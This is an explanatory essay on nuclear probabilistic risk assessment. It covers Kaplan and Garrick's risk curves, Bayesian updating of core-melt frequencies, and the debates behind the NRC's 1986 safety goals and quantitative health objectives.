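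Kaplan and Garrick define a scale of confidence using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person would have, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or lower. If someone gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, others know how confident that person is, even though the race will happen only once.

Coins show how the two ideas fit together. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The frequency of heads in 10,000 future tosses is unknown, so the answer is a curve p(φ) over the possible frequencies φ. The first answer follows from the second, because it is the curve's mean:

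$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \phi\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Different curves can give the same single probability. An ordinary coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, and so does a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, if the assessor has no idea which. The curve for the ordinary coin is a narrow peak around 0.5, while the curve for the trick coin has two spikes, at 0 and 1, and a single toss will show which spike is correct.

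### From one curve to a family of curves

When analysts present a risk curve, someone usually asks how confident they are in it. The curve already expresses confidence, so the question seems to ask how confident they are in their confidence. Kaplan and Garrick gave it a meaning by imagining that the plant ran many, many times. The records would then show how often each scenario occurred, and these frequencies would give one risk curve. Nobody has run the experiment, so the analyst needs a probability distribution for each frequency:

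$$R = \{(s_i,\ p_i(\phi_i),\ x_i)\}$$

The graph becomes a family of risk curves, each labelled with a level of confidence. If the curve labelled 90 percent passes through 5×10⁻⁵ at $10 billion, the analyst is 90 percent confident that accidents causing at least $10 billion in damage happen no more often than 5×10⁻⁵ times a year.

The distribution for an accident's frequency is calculated from the distributions for its parts. *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (Kaplan, 1981) proposed doing ordinary arithmetic with distributions in place of numbers. In the simplest case, each uncertain number becomes a short list of values with probabilities. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling either 0.01 or 0.1 times a year, and its emergency cooling then fails either once in 1,000 times or once in 100. If the two values in each pair are equally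 likely and the two uncertainties are unrelated, the four combinations are equally likely. They give melt frequencies of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ (twice) and 10⁻³ per year, with a mean of about 3×10⁻⁴.

The two uncertainties may be related, however. If both values depend on the quality of the plant's maintenance, which the analyst doesn't know, then either both are low or both are high. Only 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ remain possible, and the mean rises to about 5×10⁻⁴. This dependence between the uncertainties can raise the mean even if the failures themselves are independent for any given quality of maintenance.

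### Updating on 1,000 reactor-years without a melt

Kaplan and Garrick used Bayes' theorem to revise these distributions as evidence arrives:

$$p(\phi \mid E) = \frac{p(\phi)\, p(E \mid \phi)}{p(E)}$$

The prior p(φ) is the probability of a frequency φ before the evidence E, and p(E | φ) is the probability of the evidence if φ is the true frequency. Dividing by p(E) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

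In this example, an assessor considers three possible melt frequencies for a group of similar reactors, which then run for 1,000 reactor-years without a melt. If the melt frequency is φ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no melt in that time is e^(−1000φ).

| Melt frequency per reactor-year | Probability before | Chance of no melt in 1,000 reactor-years | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
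| 10⁻⁵ | 0.30 | 0.990 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.55 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.20 | 0.368 | 0.09 |

The first row of the last column is 0.30 × 0.990 divided by 0.823, which is the sum of the three such products. The mean frequency before the evidence is

$$0.3 \times 10^{-5} + 0.5 \times 10^{-4} + 0.2 \times 10^{-3} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$$

and afterwards it is about 1.5×10⁻⁴. Nearly all of the fall comes from the highest frequency, which loses more than half its probability.

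"These reactors melt at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year" and "there were no melts in 1,000 reactor-years" are claims about the world, true or false whatever anyone believes. The 0.55 in the last column is a claim about evidence, since it describes how far the record and the assessor's earlier knowledge support the rate of 10⁻⁴. The mean, 1.5×10⁻⁴, is also a claim about evidence. It is very nearly the assessor's probability that a given reactor will melt in the coming year, although the assessor is certain that the frequency is not 1.5×10⁻⁴, because that is not one of the three candidates.

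This matters when a regulator compares the mean with a target of 10⁻⁴. The assessor's mean falls below the target after about 1,900 reactor-years without a melt, which takes a fleet of 100 reactors 19 years. The reactors would then meet the target without any physical change. One melt in the first 1,000 reactor-years would instead have raised the mean to about 6.4×10⁻⁴, although the reactors would be no more dangerous than before.

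A thousand years without a melt are likely at either of the two lower frequencies, so the record gives very little evidence about which is right. Kaplan described the same problem in animal tests of toxic doses. If 100 mice stay healthy, the true rate of illness is probably not high, but the test can't show how low it is. Parry (1981), in a letter about the Reactor Safety Study, wrote that a record without melts was consistent with the study's estimate but gave no information about whether the estimate was valid. That is slightly too strong, since the record is evidence against high frequencies.

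### Accidents that are not on the list

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had worried about accidents missing from its trees, and any list of triplets has gaps too. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the risk analysis of every alternative to reactors also has gaps, so the gaps are no basis for choosing between them. But the gaps can differ in size, because a technology with a long record of accidents is less likely to produce an unforeseen kind of accident than one with a short record.

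Kaplan and Garrick also added a category, s_{N+1}, for all unlisted scenarios. The analyst gives this "other" category a frequency distribution and updates it like the rest, using the evidence that no such scenario has yet happened at any plant, since any that had would be on the list.

This replaces a vague worry with a number that people can debate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. As the worked example shows, a record with no unlisted kinds of accident barely changes the analyst's opinion about frequencies near the target. The count of such accidents also stays at zero because each new kind is added to the list after it happens. When Rasmussen's team added the Browns Ferry fire to its study, for example, the count for "other" returned to zero. A better guide is how often accidents have happened that were of a kind not listed at the time.

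When the NRC later assessed five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom again, it reported that analysts and operators had since found new types of failure, such as failure of the seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water. They had also found new ways for operators to save the core. The "other" category covers only the missing failures, so an analyst who adds it should also allow for the missing recoveries.

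### The Zion and Indian Point studies

Garrick's firm, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, did much to bring the scheme into use. It worked on risk studies of two plants near large cities, Zion near Chicago and Indian Point north of New York. The *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982) filled 12 volumes. Two utilities, the Power Authority of the State of New York and Consolidated Edison, paid for it, and the firm carried it out with the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and others. The study covered floods, high winds and aircraft crashes, as well as the fires and earthquakes that had concerned the Lewis Committee.

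A study of one plant has to combine that plant's short record with what is known about others. Kaplan and Garrick described how to do this for turbine trips, which are automatic shutdowns of the turbine. The records of similar plants show how much the trip rate varies from plant to plant. This spread becomes the prior for the plant being studied, and the plant's own record is the evidence.

For example, suppose a third of similar plants have one trip a year, a third have two and a third have four. If the plant has had eight trips in two years, its own record averages four a year, and the group averages 2.3. The update gives 3.6, close to the plant's own record, because eight trips are a lot of evidence. For core melts, the plant's own record is almost always zero, so other plants and the analyst's model largely determine the estimate.

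The NRC had outsiders check both the Zion and Indian Point studies. Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, a team of 13 from Sandia National Laboratories and a consulting firm, reviewed the Zion study in *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*. Criticisms of that study's failure data, its treatment of human error and the way it carried uncertainties through the calculation still applied to the Indian Point study. The reviewers revised their Indian Point reviews in light of the plant owners' comments, and GAO (1983), Congress's audit office, based its summary of the findings on the revised versions.

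At a public meeting of the NRC, Chairman Nunzio Palladino said the staff had offered to walk the commissioners through the Indian Point study to help them better understand its techniques and the uncertainty in its results.

### The frequency of a plant that exists once

The 1981 paper was controversial from the start. Kaplan and Garrick replied to a critic named Abramson in *Some Misconceptions About Misconceptions* (1981). One lasting difficulty is saying what the unknown frequency is.

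In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick defined "frequency" as the average rate in a thought experiment in which a particular plant runs for millions of years. A real plant would wear out long before then, and its owners would replace its parts and staff. The imagined plant has to stay the same for the whole period, so its accident rate depends only on how it is built and run. Their "frequency" is therefore much closer to a physical tendency of the plant than to a count of accidents, and it shares the propensity reading's problem of deciding what counts as the plant.

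The problem is most acute for events that may not be random. Kaplan (1993), in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, tried to clarify the vocabulary for such cases in response to research on whether a melted core would breach the steel liner of one type of containment building. Physics may determine the outcome, so that in a given kind of accident the liner either always fails or never does. The frequency is then 1 or 0, as with the trick coin, and an assessor who says "0.3" is describing only the state of the evidence.

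The degree-of-belief reading can avoid the imaginary plant. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) describes how an assessor can judge a series of events to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the assessor's probabilities. For reactor-years, one melt in ten years would be equally probable whichever year it fell in. An assessor who judges an endless series to be exchangeable can treat it as having an unknown long-run frequency, with a probability distribution over that frequency. The frequency therefore depends on a judgement that the events are similar, which can be wrong. Reactor-years before and after the changes that followed Three Mile Island are not exchangeable, and neither are the early and late years of an ageing plant.

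George Apostolakis, whom Kaplan and Garrick thanked for his advice, went further. In a 1990 passage that Flage and colleagues quote, he wrote that there is only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from not knowing whether a statement is true. He considered distinguishing between kinds of probability a convenience for studying complex systems. Robert Winkler, a specialist in decision analysis, called the distinction between randomness and ignorance fundamentally flawed but thought it useful in practice.

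The disagreement affects what a regulator can say about a plant, although it does not change the arithmetic. If the frequency is a real property, a plant can be over the target even though every competent assessor thinks it is under. If the frequency is only a convenience, "over the target" has to be a statement about the evidence, such as that the mean is too high.

### Whether rational assessors must agree

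Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk is relative to what the observer knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was safe, though anybody who knew there was a rattlesnake inside would have disagreed. They also held, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same family of curves, so any difference between their curves would be an error.

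A dispute from 1979 suggests that this is hard to achieve. Apostolakis and his colleague Mosleh had used Bayes' theorem to estimate the core-melt frequency. They based a very broad prior on the operating record and treated the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, adjusted for its critics' objections, as evidence. In *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, Martz (1979) objected that they had reversed the roles of the two sources. He put the adjusted estimate into the prior and used the record, zero melts in 310 reactor-years, as the evidence. Apostolakis and Mosleh replied that evidence doesn't have to be statistical, and that for events as rare as meltdowns it will almost always consist of experts' opinions.

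Their means were close, at 1.7×10⁻⁴ for Apostolakis and Mosleh and 1.5×10⁻⁴ for Martz. Their 5th percentiles differed more, with Martz's almost three times Apostolakis and Mosleh's. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer regardless of the order of the evidence, so the difference must come from how each side turned the evidence into numbers.

Martz also ran the calculation with the study's original, unadjusted estimate. He had to choose a curve to represent it, and tried matching two pairs of its published percentiles. The mean was 1.2×10⁻⁴ when he matched the 5th and 95th percentiles and 7.8×10⁻⁵ when he matched the 50th and 95th, so the choice of pair determined whether the mean was above or below 10⁻⁴.

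The operating record of 310 reactor-years lowered the mean in Martz's main result by only about 2 percent. The record left out the accident at Three Mile Island, because engineers did not establish until the 1980s how much of the reactor's fuel had melted. Counting the accident as one melt would have raised his mean by half, to 2.3×10⁻⁴.

Kaplan later suggested calling the scheme's probabilities "evidence-based", because "subjective" made people think of moods and personalities. He advised analysts to ask experts for their evidence, never their opinions, then write all of it in a list that the whole group accepts and apply Bayes' theorem to one item at a time. This is a good way to find out why people disagree, but somebody has to judge how probable each item would be at each possible frequency. Martz and his opponents disagreed about these probabilities even though they had the same list.

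The claim that rational people must agree is therefore true only if "the same evidence" includes the same starting probabilities and the same way of interpreting every item. Everyone accepts one starting point for coupons in a well-mixed basket, but there is no accepted one for the melt frequency of a reactor. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, argued that peer review is an essential part of a risk assessment. One would expect this of a subjectivist, because if the evidence doesn't determine the numbers, other experts need to examine the judgements that did.

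### What a single probability leaves out

If all the uncertainty is the assessor's own, it may seem simpler to give one probability instead of a distribution, and for a single reactor in a single year this loses nothing. Before seeing any evidence, the assessor in the worked example would give a probability of 2.5×10⁻⁴, and so would a second assessor who was certain that the frequency was 2.5×10⁻⁴.

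The two assessors would differ about a fleet of reactors. Over 10,000 reactor-years, the second puts the probability of at least one melt at 92 percent. The first puts it at only 54 percent, because there is a good chance that all the reactors are safer than the mean frequency suggests. The first also sees a 20 percent chance that they are all much more dangerous, in which case about ten melts are likely. Both assessors expect the same number of melts on average, but a government deciding how many reactors to build might care a great deal about how their forecasts differ.

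The two assessors would also respond differently to evidence. After 1,000 reactor-years without a melt, the first assessor's mean would fall to 1.5×10⁻⁴, while the second's would stay the same. The distribution shows how much an assessor could still learn, and so whether research is worth paying for.

### The same numbers on weaker knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, accepts that probabilities can express ignorance but thinks they don't show how strong the knowledge behind them is, which a decision-maker needs to know. Aven, Flage and their colleagues write a probability as P(A | K), where K is the background knowledge it is based on. Two assessors can give the same probability even if one has plenty of relevant data and a reliable model while the other has little data and relies on strong assumptions.

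Weak knowledge often makes the distribution wider, and Kaplan and Garrick could answer that it should. But an assumption can also make the distribution narrower than the knowledge justifies. If an analyst assumes that two pumps fail independently, the distribution leaves out the possibility that they don't, just as Lewis and colleagues' average gives no weight to a missing model.

Flage and colleagues think that probability alone may be enough when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision, because that person knows what the probabilities are based on. A regulator usually gets them from someone else, and in nuclear power from studies that the plant owners may have paid for. Flage and colleagues therefore want the assessor to provide the background knowledge along with the probabilities. This seems right and fits Kaplan's advice to write down the evidence.

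Replacing probabilities with intervals is less helpful here. Experts who can't agree on a distribution may still agree on its limits, which are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ in the worked example. This interval doesn't overstate what the experts know, but it contains the target of 10⁻⁴, so the regulator still doesn't know whether the reactors meet the target.

### Why its authors disliked limits

Regulators later compared the means of such distributions with fixed numbers, a use that Kaplan and Garrick did not recommend. Kaplan and Garrick argued that reducing a family of curves to one number discards a great deal of information. If one design has more small accidents and another has more large ones, their curves cross, and neither design is riskier at every level of severity.

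Kaplan and Garrick also rejected the idea of an acceptable level of risk. They argued that people accept a risk only for some benefit, and that the same risk may be worth taking when the alternatives are worse. Kaplan later compared regulators' limits to speed limits, and complained that regulators set their limits without working out the costs and benefits of the available options. He thought they should ask which option is best.

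But this argument leaves out the practical advantages of a limit. Without one, a regulator with a hundred plants would need a separate cost-benefit analysis for each, and the people affected disagree about how much a benefit is worth. A limit lets the regulator settle that disagreement once and treat every plant alike. It can still give the wrong answer for a particular plant. A plant with a mean of 9×10⁻⁵ meets a limit of 10⁻⁴, even if a cheap new valve would halve the figure. Kaplan and Garrick would call that plant's risk unacceptable until somebody installed the valve.

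## The NRC's 1986 safety goals

Kaplan and Garrick disliked fixed limits on risk, but the NRC was already drafting some when their paper appeared in 1981. US law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", and Congress let the regulator decide what that meant. For decades the regulator did so through engineering rules, without stating how much risk remained at a plant that followed them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC took seven years and several drafts to do this, a process Hossein Nourbakhsh traces in the agency's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

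### Paired limits in 1980

The first full proposal came in October 1980 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts who advise the NRC. In 1976 the ACRS had suggested that a serious accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The 1980 proposal had separate rules for damage to the reactor, the risk to the people living nearest the plant, and the total number of deaths. Each rule had an upper limit, above which the risk would be unacceptable, and a lower goal.

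The ACRS chose its numbers for cancer deaths by comparing reactors with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which a large plant generates in a little over a year. For the same output from a reactor, the ACRS proposed an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths and a goal of 2. The limit and goal for early deaths, which happen soon after an accident, were one-fifth as high. A plant that met all the limits would still have to make any improvement that cost less than a threshold, tentatively $1 million for each cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted.

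The ACRS gave early deaths more weight when they happened in the same accident. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths counted as about 4,000. Kaplan and Garrick had complained that multiplying probability by consequence gives an accident the same risk as one that is a hundred times worse but a hundred times rarer. With the ACRS's exponent, the worse accident has about 2.5 times the risk. The Commission left this weighting out of its numerical limits.

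The goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The ACRS doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a reactor's rate was much lower, because sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures complicate the calculation. The figure therefore began partly as a judgement about how low a rate analysts could demonstrate. The ACRS also limited the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactivity, because it didn't want to rely only on preventing melts.

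The limits applied to expected values, or means. The ACRS knew that independent estimates of the same risk would differ widely and noted that the mean reflects some of this uncertainty.

### Other routes to one in 10,000

Many other groups proposed how safe a reactor should be. Solomon and Nelson (1982) assessed about 90 safety criteria and goals in a note for the research organisation RAND. Two of the industry proposals used the same figure as the ACRS but arrived at it differently.

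The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen at most about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. From this it derived a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The Forum argued that this limit would also reduce economic damage and stress for people living nearby.

Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell of General Atomic, a reactor company, started from the expected lifetime of the whole US nuclear programme. They put the rate of an accident with an even chance of happening in that time at 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years. They wanted plants to survive any such accident without injuring the public. Over the same period, an accident with a rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 7 percent chance of happening. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ the chance is below 1 percent, and they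 did not expect accidents that rare to affect the public at all. These percentages depend on the size of the programme. With twice as many reactors, an accident with a rate of 10⁻⁴ would have a 75 percent chance of happening.

Chauncey Starr of EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, proposed two risk limits instead of one. A nuclear plant could impose a yearly risk of death of at most 10⁻⁴ per person, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life, but engineers should design it for a risk at least a thousand times lower to allow for errors in the calculation. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards allowed for uncertainty partly by using the mean.

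### The drafts of 1982 and 1983

The Commission published its first draft for comment in February 1982. It proposed two general goals, numerical limits on the risk of death, and a guideline that a reactor should "normally" have less than a one in 10,000 chance of a large-scale core melt each year. It added the core-melt guideline because risk calculations were very uncertain, especially estimates of an accident's consequences. An analyst can check whether a plant meets a core-melt limit without predicting where the wind will carry the radioactivity or how fast people will evacuate.

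The ACRS's pair of numbers had become a single number, with no upper limit beyond which a plant would be unacceptable. The word "normally" allowed exceptions. The guideline also did not specify whether the one in 10,000 was a mean, a median or something else.

The draft included a cost-benefit guideline of $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose. If 1,000 people each receive one rem, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem. The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed $100 per person-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By that conversion, the Commission was willing to require spending of about $10 million per life saved.

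In January 1983 the commissioners met to review a later draft, and their staff marked the changes on the NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1983). The draft now made the core-melt objective "subordinate" to the limits on deaths. It also explained that the Commission was not turning the numbers into regulations because the calculations were so complex and uncertain that there was "a serious question" whether anyone could verify with enough confidence that a particular plant met such a limit.

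The version the Commission issued later that year was for a two-year evaluation. The staff could use it to examine regulations and set research priorities, but not to license plants, and nobody could litigate the goals in the Commission's hearings. The cost-benefit guideline now applied mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical objectives.

To evaluate the goals, the staff checked whether they would have changed a few earlier regulatory decisions. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but according to the NRC's history, this result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. It is therefore weak evidence in the goals' favour. In March 1986 the ACRS raised the same concern about future decisions, complaining that the staff still had no proper guidance on how to use such uncertain numbers.

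### Two general goals and two limits on deaths

The commissioners agreed on a final text in late June 1986, two months after the Chernobyl disaster, and issued it in August as *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*. They kept both qualitative goals from 1983. Under the individual goal, nuclear plants should not add significantly to anyone's risk of death or illness. Under the societal goal, the risks from these plants should be similar to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

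To judge whether plants met these goals, the Commission adopted two quantitative health objectives (QHOs). Each limits the added risk to 0.1 percent of a risk that people already face. The NRC put the existing risk of death at about 5 in 10,000 per year from accidents of any kind and about 2 in 1,000 per year from cancer.

| | Death soon after a reactor accident | Death from cancer caused by the plant |
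|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5×10⁻⁴, from all other accidents | 2×10⁻³, from all other causes of cancer |
| Limit on added risk per year | 5×10⁻⁷, or one in 2 million | 2×10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000 |
| People included | Average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | Population within 10 miles of the site |

One in 2 million is also the chance of death by lightning given in Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study. The Commission thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about living there, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. A plant could therefore miss a QHO and still meet the qualitative goal.

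Neither QHO compares the risks of nuclear power with those of other ways of generating electricity. The ACRS had compared reactors directly with coal in 1980, but the 1986 limits do not depend on the risks of coal power. ACRS members were divided over whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or only about as safe.

The Commission wrote the cancer objective as a limit on the risk to a population, but the total number of deaths it allows also rises with the number of people near the plant. It allows an average of 0.1 cancer deaths a year if 50,000 people live within 10 miles, and two if a million do. In 1985 the ACRS pointed out that this makes it a limit on individual risk.

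The distance used also affects how strict the cancer limit is. Earlier drafts used 50 miles. A circle with that radius has 25 times the area of one with a 10-mile radius, so if people are evenly spread and nearly all the radiation falls within 10 miles, the average risk in the larger circle is about 25 times lower. The Commission chose 10 miles because most of the significant exposure would happen there.

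### Averages over neighbours and over the year

In 1980 the ACRS wanted to limit the risk to the most exposed person, but the QHO for early deaths limits the average risk to people living within a mile of the plant boundary. Analysts calculate this average by adding up the residents' individual risks and dividing by the number of residents. People who live usually downwind of a plant may therefore face a risk above the limit even if the plant meets it. If nobody lives within a mile, the analyst has to assume that one person lives a mile from the boundary.

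The QHOs also average risk over a year. NRC staff (1998) noted that the risk can be much higher for short periods, such as when operators of a pressurised water reactor lower the cooling water level during a shutdown. Suppose the risk of early death near a plant is 3×10⁻⁷ per year for 51 weeks and 5×10⁻⁶ per year, ten times the limit, for one week. The average over the year is 3.9×10⁻⁷, so the plant meets the objective. The staff suggested that a separate limit for such periods might be appropriate.

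### Dropping the core-melt objective

In 1985, the ACRS asked for more attention to a mean core-melt frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. In the final statement, the Commission dropped the core-melt objective and the cost-benefit guideline. It promised instead to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no US plant would have a severe core damage accident. It explained that such accidents can erode public confidence and make the industry's future less stable, apart from their effects on health.

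Taken literally, this promise is stricter than the number it replaced. A fleet of 100 reactors accumulates 4,000 reactor-years in 40 years. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core damage accident in that time is 33 percent. To cut the chance to 5 percent, the rate would have to be about 1.3×10⁻⁵. But the Commission did not attach a probability to "reasonable assurance", so an analyst could not calculate whether the fleet provided it.

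The QHOs do not replace the dropped core-melt objective, because a plant can meet them even if its core is quite likely to melt. A plant with a core-melt rate of 10⁻³ per reactor-year, ten times the dropped objective, would meet the QHO for early deaths if a melt had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing the average person within a mile. A strong containment building might achieve this. A hundred such plants would have about one core melt every ten years. In 1990 the Commission brought back 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as a benchmark.

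The Commission also proposed a guideline that the mean frequency of large releases of radioactivity should be below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The ACRS had recommended a similar figure in April 1986. But the Commission only asked its staff to study the guideline and did not define "large". If a large release killed one in ten of the people within a mile, the guideline would limit their risk of early death from such releases to 10⁻⁷ per year, a fifth of what the QHO allows. The Commission meant the guideline to help the staff apply the QHOs, but it could be the stricter test.

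### Aiming points

The commissioners described their numerical objectives as "aiming points or numerical benchmarks", a phrase they had already used in the NRC's 1983 draft. They did so because the methods were uncertain and the data had gaps, which made it hard to tell whether a plant had met an objective. Plants still had to follow every existing regulation. A calculation that used the goals could be one factor in a licensing decision but not the only basis for it.

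A plant that missed a QHO faced no automatic consequences. The Commission mainly wanted to use the QHOs to judge whether its regulations were adequate. If many plants obeyed all the rules and still had calculated risks above the QHOs, this would suggest the rules were too weak. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) told the commissioners that the 1986 policy was not a regulation but had influenced regulatory actions, especially the guidelines for deciding whether to require changes at existing plants.

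In the 1983 draft, the commissioners wrote that they were discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths", and compared nuclear power with driving, swimming and flying. A person can die from taking an acceptable risk, and the death is still unacceptable. On this view, one fatal accident would not by itself show that a plant had missed the goals or that the goals were too lax.

### Sabotage

The Commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Analysts can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail. But saboteurs choose their targets and may attack several safety systems at once, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

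Excluding sabotage is reasonable, but it means that meeting the QHOs shows only that a plant's risk from accidents is low. The plant's total risk is higher by an unknown amount, and a plant that is easy to sabotage gets the same result as one that is well guarded. The Commission said it intended to keep the risk of sabotage very low, but it could not support this with a number because, by its own account, it had no way to calculate one.

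In 1980, the ACRS had treated sabotage differently, as one of the reasons not to set a goal far below 10⁻⁴, because a calculation that left sabotage out could not support such a low figure. The Commission was asking for much lower numbers, such as 5×10⁻⁷ for early deaths. At that level, the risk from sabotage could easily be larger than the calculated risk.

### Why the mean

The Commission decided to compare mean estimates with the QHOs, so uncertainty about a plant counts against it. A core-melt target of 10⁻⁴ shows how much difference this can make. If the distribution of possible rates is lognormal, with median m, and the 95th percentile is k times the median, then

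$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln k}{1.645}$$

Suppose two plants both have a median core-melt rate of 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, but analysts know less about the second:

| | First plant (k = 5) | Second plant (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 8×10⁻⁵ | 1.3×10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| Chance that the true rate is above 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 31% |

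Both plants meet the target at the median and miss it at the 95th percentile. At the mean, the second plant misses the target while the first meets it, solely because the second plant's estimate is more uncertain. With this median, the mean reaches 10⁻⁴ when k is about 7.

The main advantage of the mean is that it can be added across plants and accident sequences. If a regulator adds up the mean accident rates for 100 plants, the total is the expected number of accidents per year, even if the same gap in knowledge affects every estimate. Medians and 95th percentiles do not generally add up this way. A plant's mean accident rate is also the sum of the means for its accident sequences, so an analyst can see how much each sequence contributes. Since a wider distribution raises the mean, plant owners cannot improve their results by leaving the accident rate more uncertain.

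The disadvantage is that the mean of a skewed distribution depends heavily on its upper tail, which is often the part with the least evidence. For the second plant, the mean is more than two and a half times the median because of high rates that the analyst thinks unlikely. Two experts who agree on the median but disagree about how high the rate could plausibly be may disagree about whether the plant passes.

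The Commission acknowledged that using the mean did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties. Many of the largest arose because engineers lacked experience with severe accidents and did not know enough about how a core melts, how radioactive material moves through the plant, or how much pressure a containment would have to withstand. A probability distribution for any of these rests largely on judgement, and so does its mean. The Commission therefore also wanted deterministic arguments, such as a demonstration that the plant can survive a specified accident however unlikely it is. Its safety policy still depended on several layers of protection, including emergency plans and sites away from large populations.

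### Asking for confidence instead

A regulator could instead require 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below the target. For the second plant to pass, its median would have to fall from 5×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, unless better data narrowed the range. This rule puts the burden of proof on the plant's owner and suits a regulator who thinks approving a dangerous plant is a much worse mistake than rejecting a safe one.

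The mean lies at about the 69th percentile for the first plant and the 76th for the second, so it does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence. A regulator who approves the first plant because its mean is below 10⁻⁴ accepts a 24 percent chance that the true rate is above the target.

But a confidence requirement has its own weaknesses. The choice between 90, 95 and 99 percent is arbitrary, and the requirement ignores how far the rate might exceed the target. An assessor who assigns a 96 percent probability to a rate of 10⁻⁵ and 4 percent to a rate of 10⁻² can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a target of 10⁻⁴, even though the mean is about 4×10⁻⁴, four times the target. The mean is the stricter test in such extreme cases. For a lognormal distribution, it exceeds the 95th percentile once k is greater than about 220.

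For a fleet, the mean seems the better choice because the public is exposed to the total number of accidents. A regulator deciding about one plant has more reason to require confidence that the rate is below the target as well, particularly if the owner could obtain more evidence. Regulators can also combine the two tests by requiring a mean below the target and limiting the probability that the true rate is far above it.

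### Asselstine and Bernthal

Two of the commissioners who approved the 1986 statement, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, published separate views with it. Both thought their colleagues had left too much undecided.

Asselstine proposed that containment should fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents. Combined with a core damage rate of 10⁻⁴, this would give a rate of 10⁻⁶ for accidents in which both the core and the containment fail, the same figure as in the large-release guideline. His colleagues objected that engineers did not understand core melts well enough to set a containment criterion. Asselstine replied that analysts had to make the same uncertain calculations to compare a plant with the QHOs. He thought that calculations good enough for the QHOs were also good enough for a containment limit.

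Asselstine was right about the inconsistency. His colleagues had a better argument when they objected that the extra limit would make the policy too detailed. A plant with a core damage rate of 10⁻⁶ and a containment that fails one time in ten releases radioactivity less often than a plant that exactly meets Asselstine's two figures, yet it would miss his containment criterion. He answered that containment is the last barrier between a melting core and the public, and that regulators should not rely on their estimates of how rarely it will be needed. That is a reason for a separate limit, even if it sometimes rejects the plant with the lower calculated risk.

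Asselstine also wanted the Commission to adopt the large-release guideline immediately and to define a large release as any that would give a person at the site boundary a whole-body dose of 5 rem, a level at which emergency planners would consider evacuation. He wanted stricter goals for new plants because he thought the Commission had set its goals with the apparent performance of existing reactors in mind, and that engineers should be able to do much better than designs from 15 or 20 years earlier.

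Bernthal's main complaint was that the public could not learn from the statement how many accidents to expect. He proposed that severe core damage should happen nationwide no more than once in 100 years on average, and an accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000 years. For 100 reactors, these limits equal 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. If the number of reactors doubled, each would have to be twice as safe to meet the national limits, whereas limits per reactor-year would allow twice as many accidents.

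For accidents with offsite damage, Bernthal also asked for at least 90 percent confidence that plants met the goal. If the 95th percentile of a plant's estimated rate is ten times the median, his condition requires a median below about 1.7×10⁻⁶. A test based on the mean would allow a median of up to 3.8×10⁻⁶, more than twice as high.

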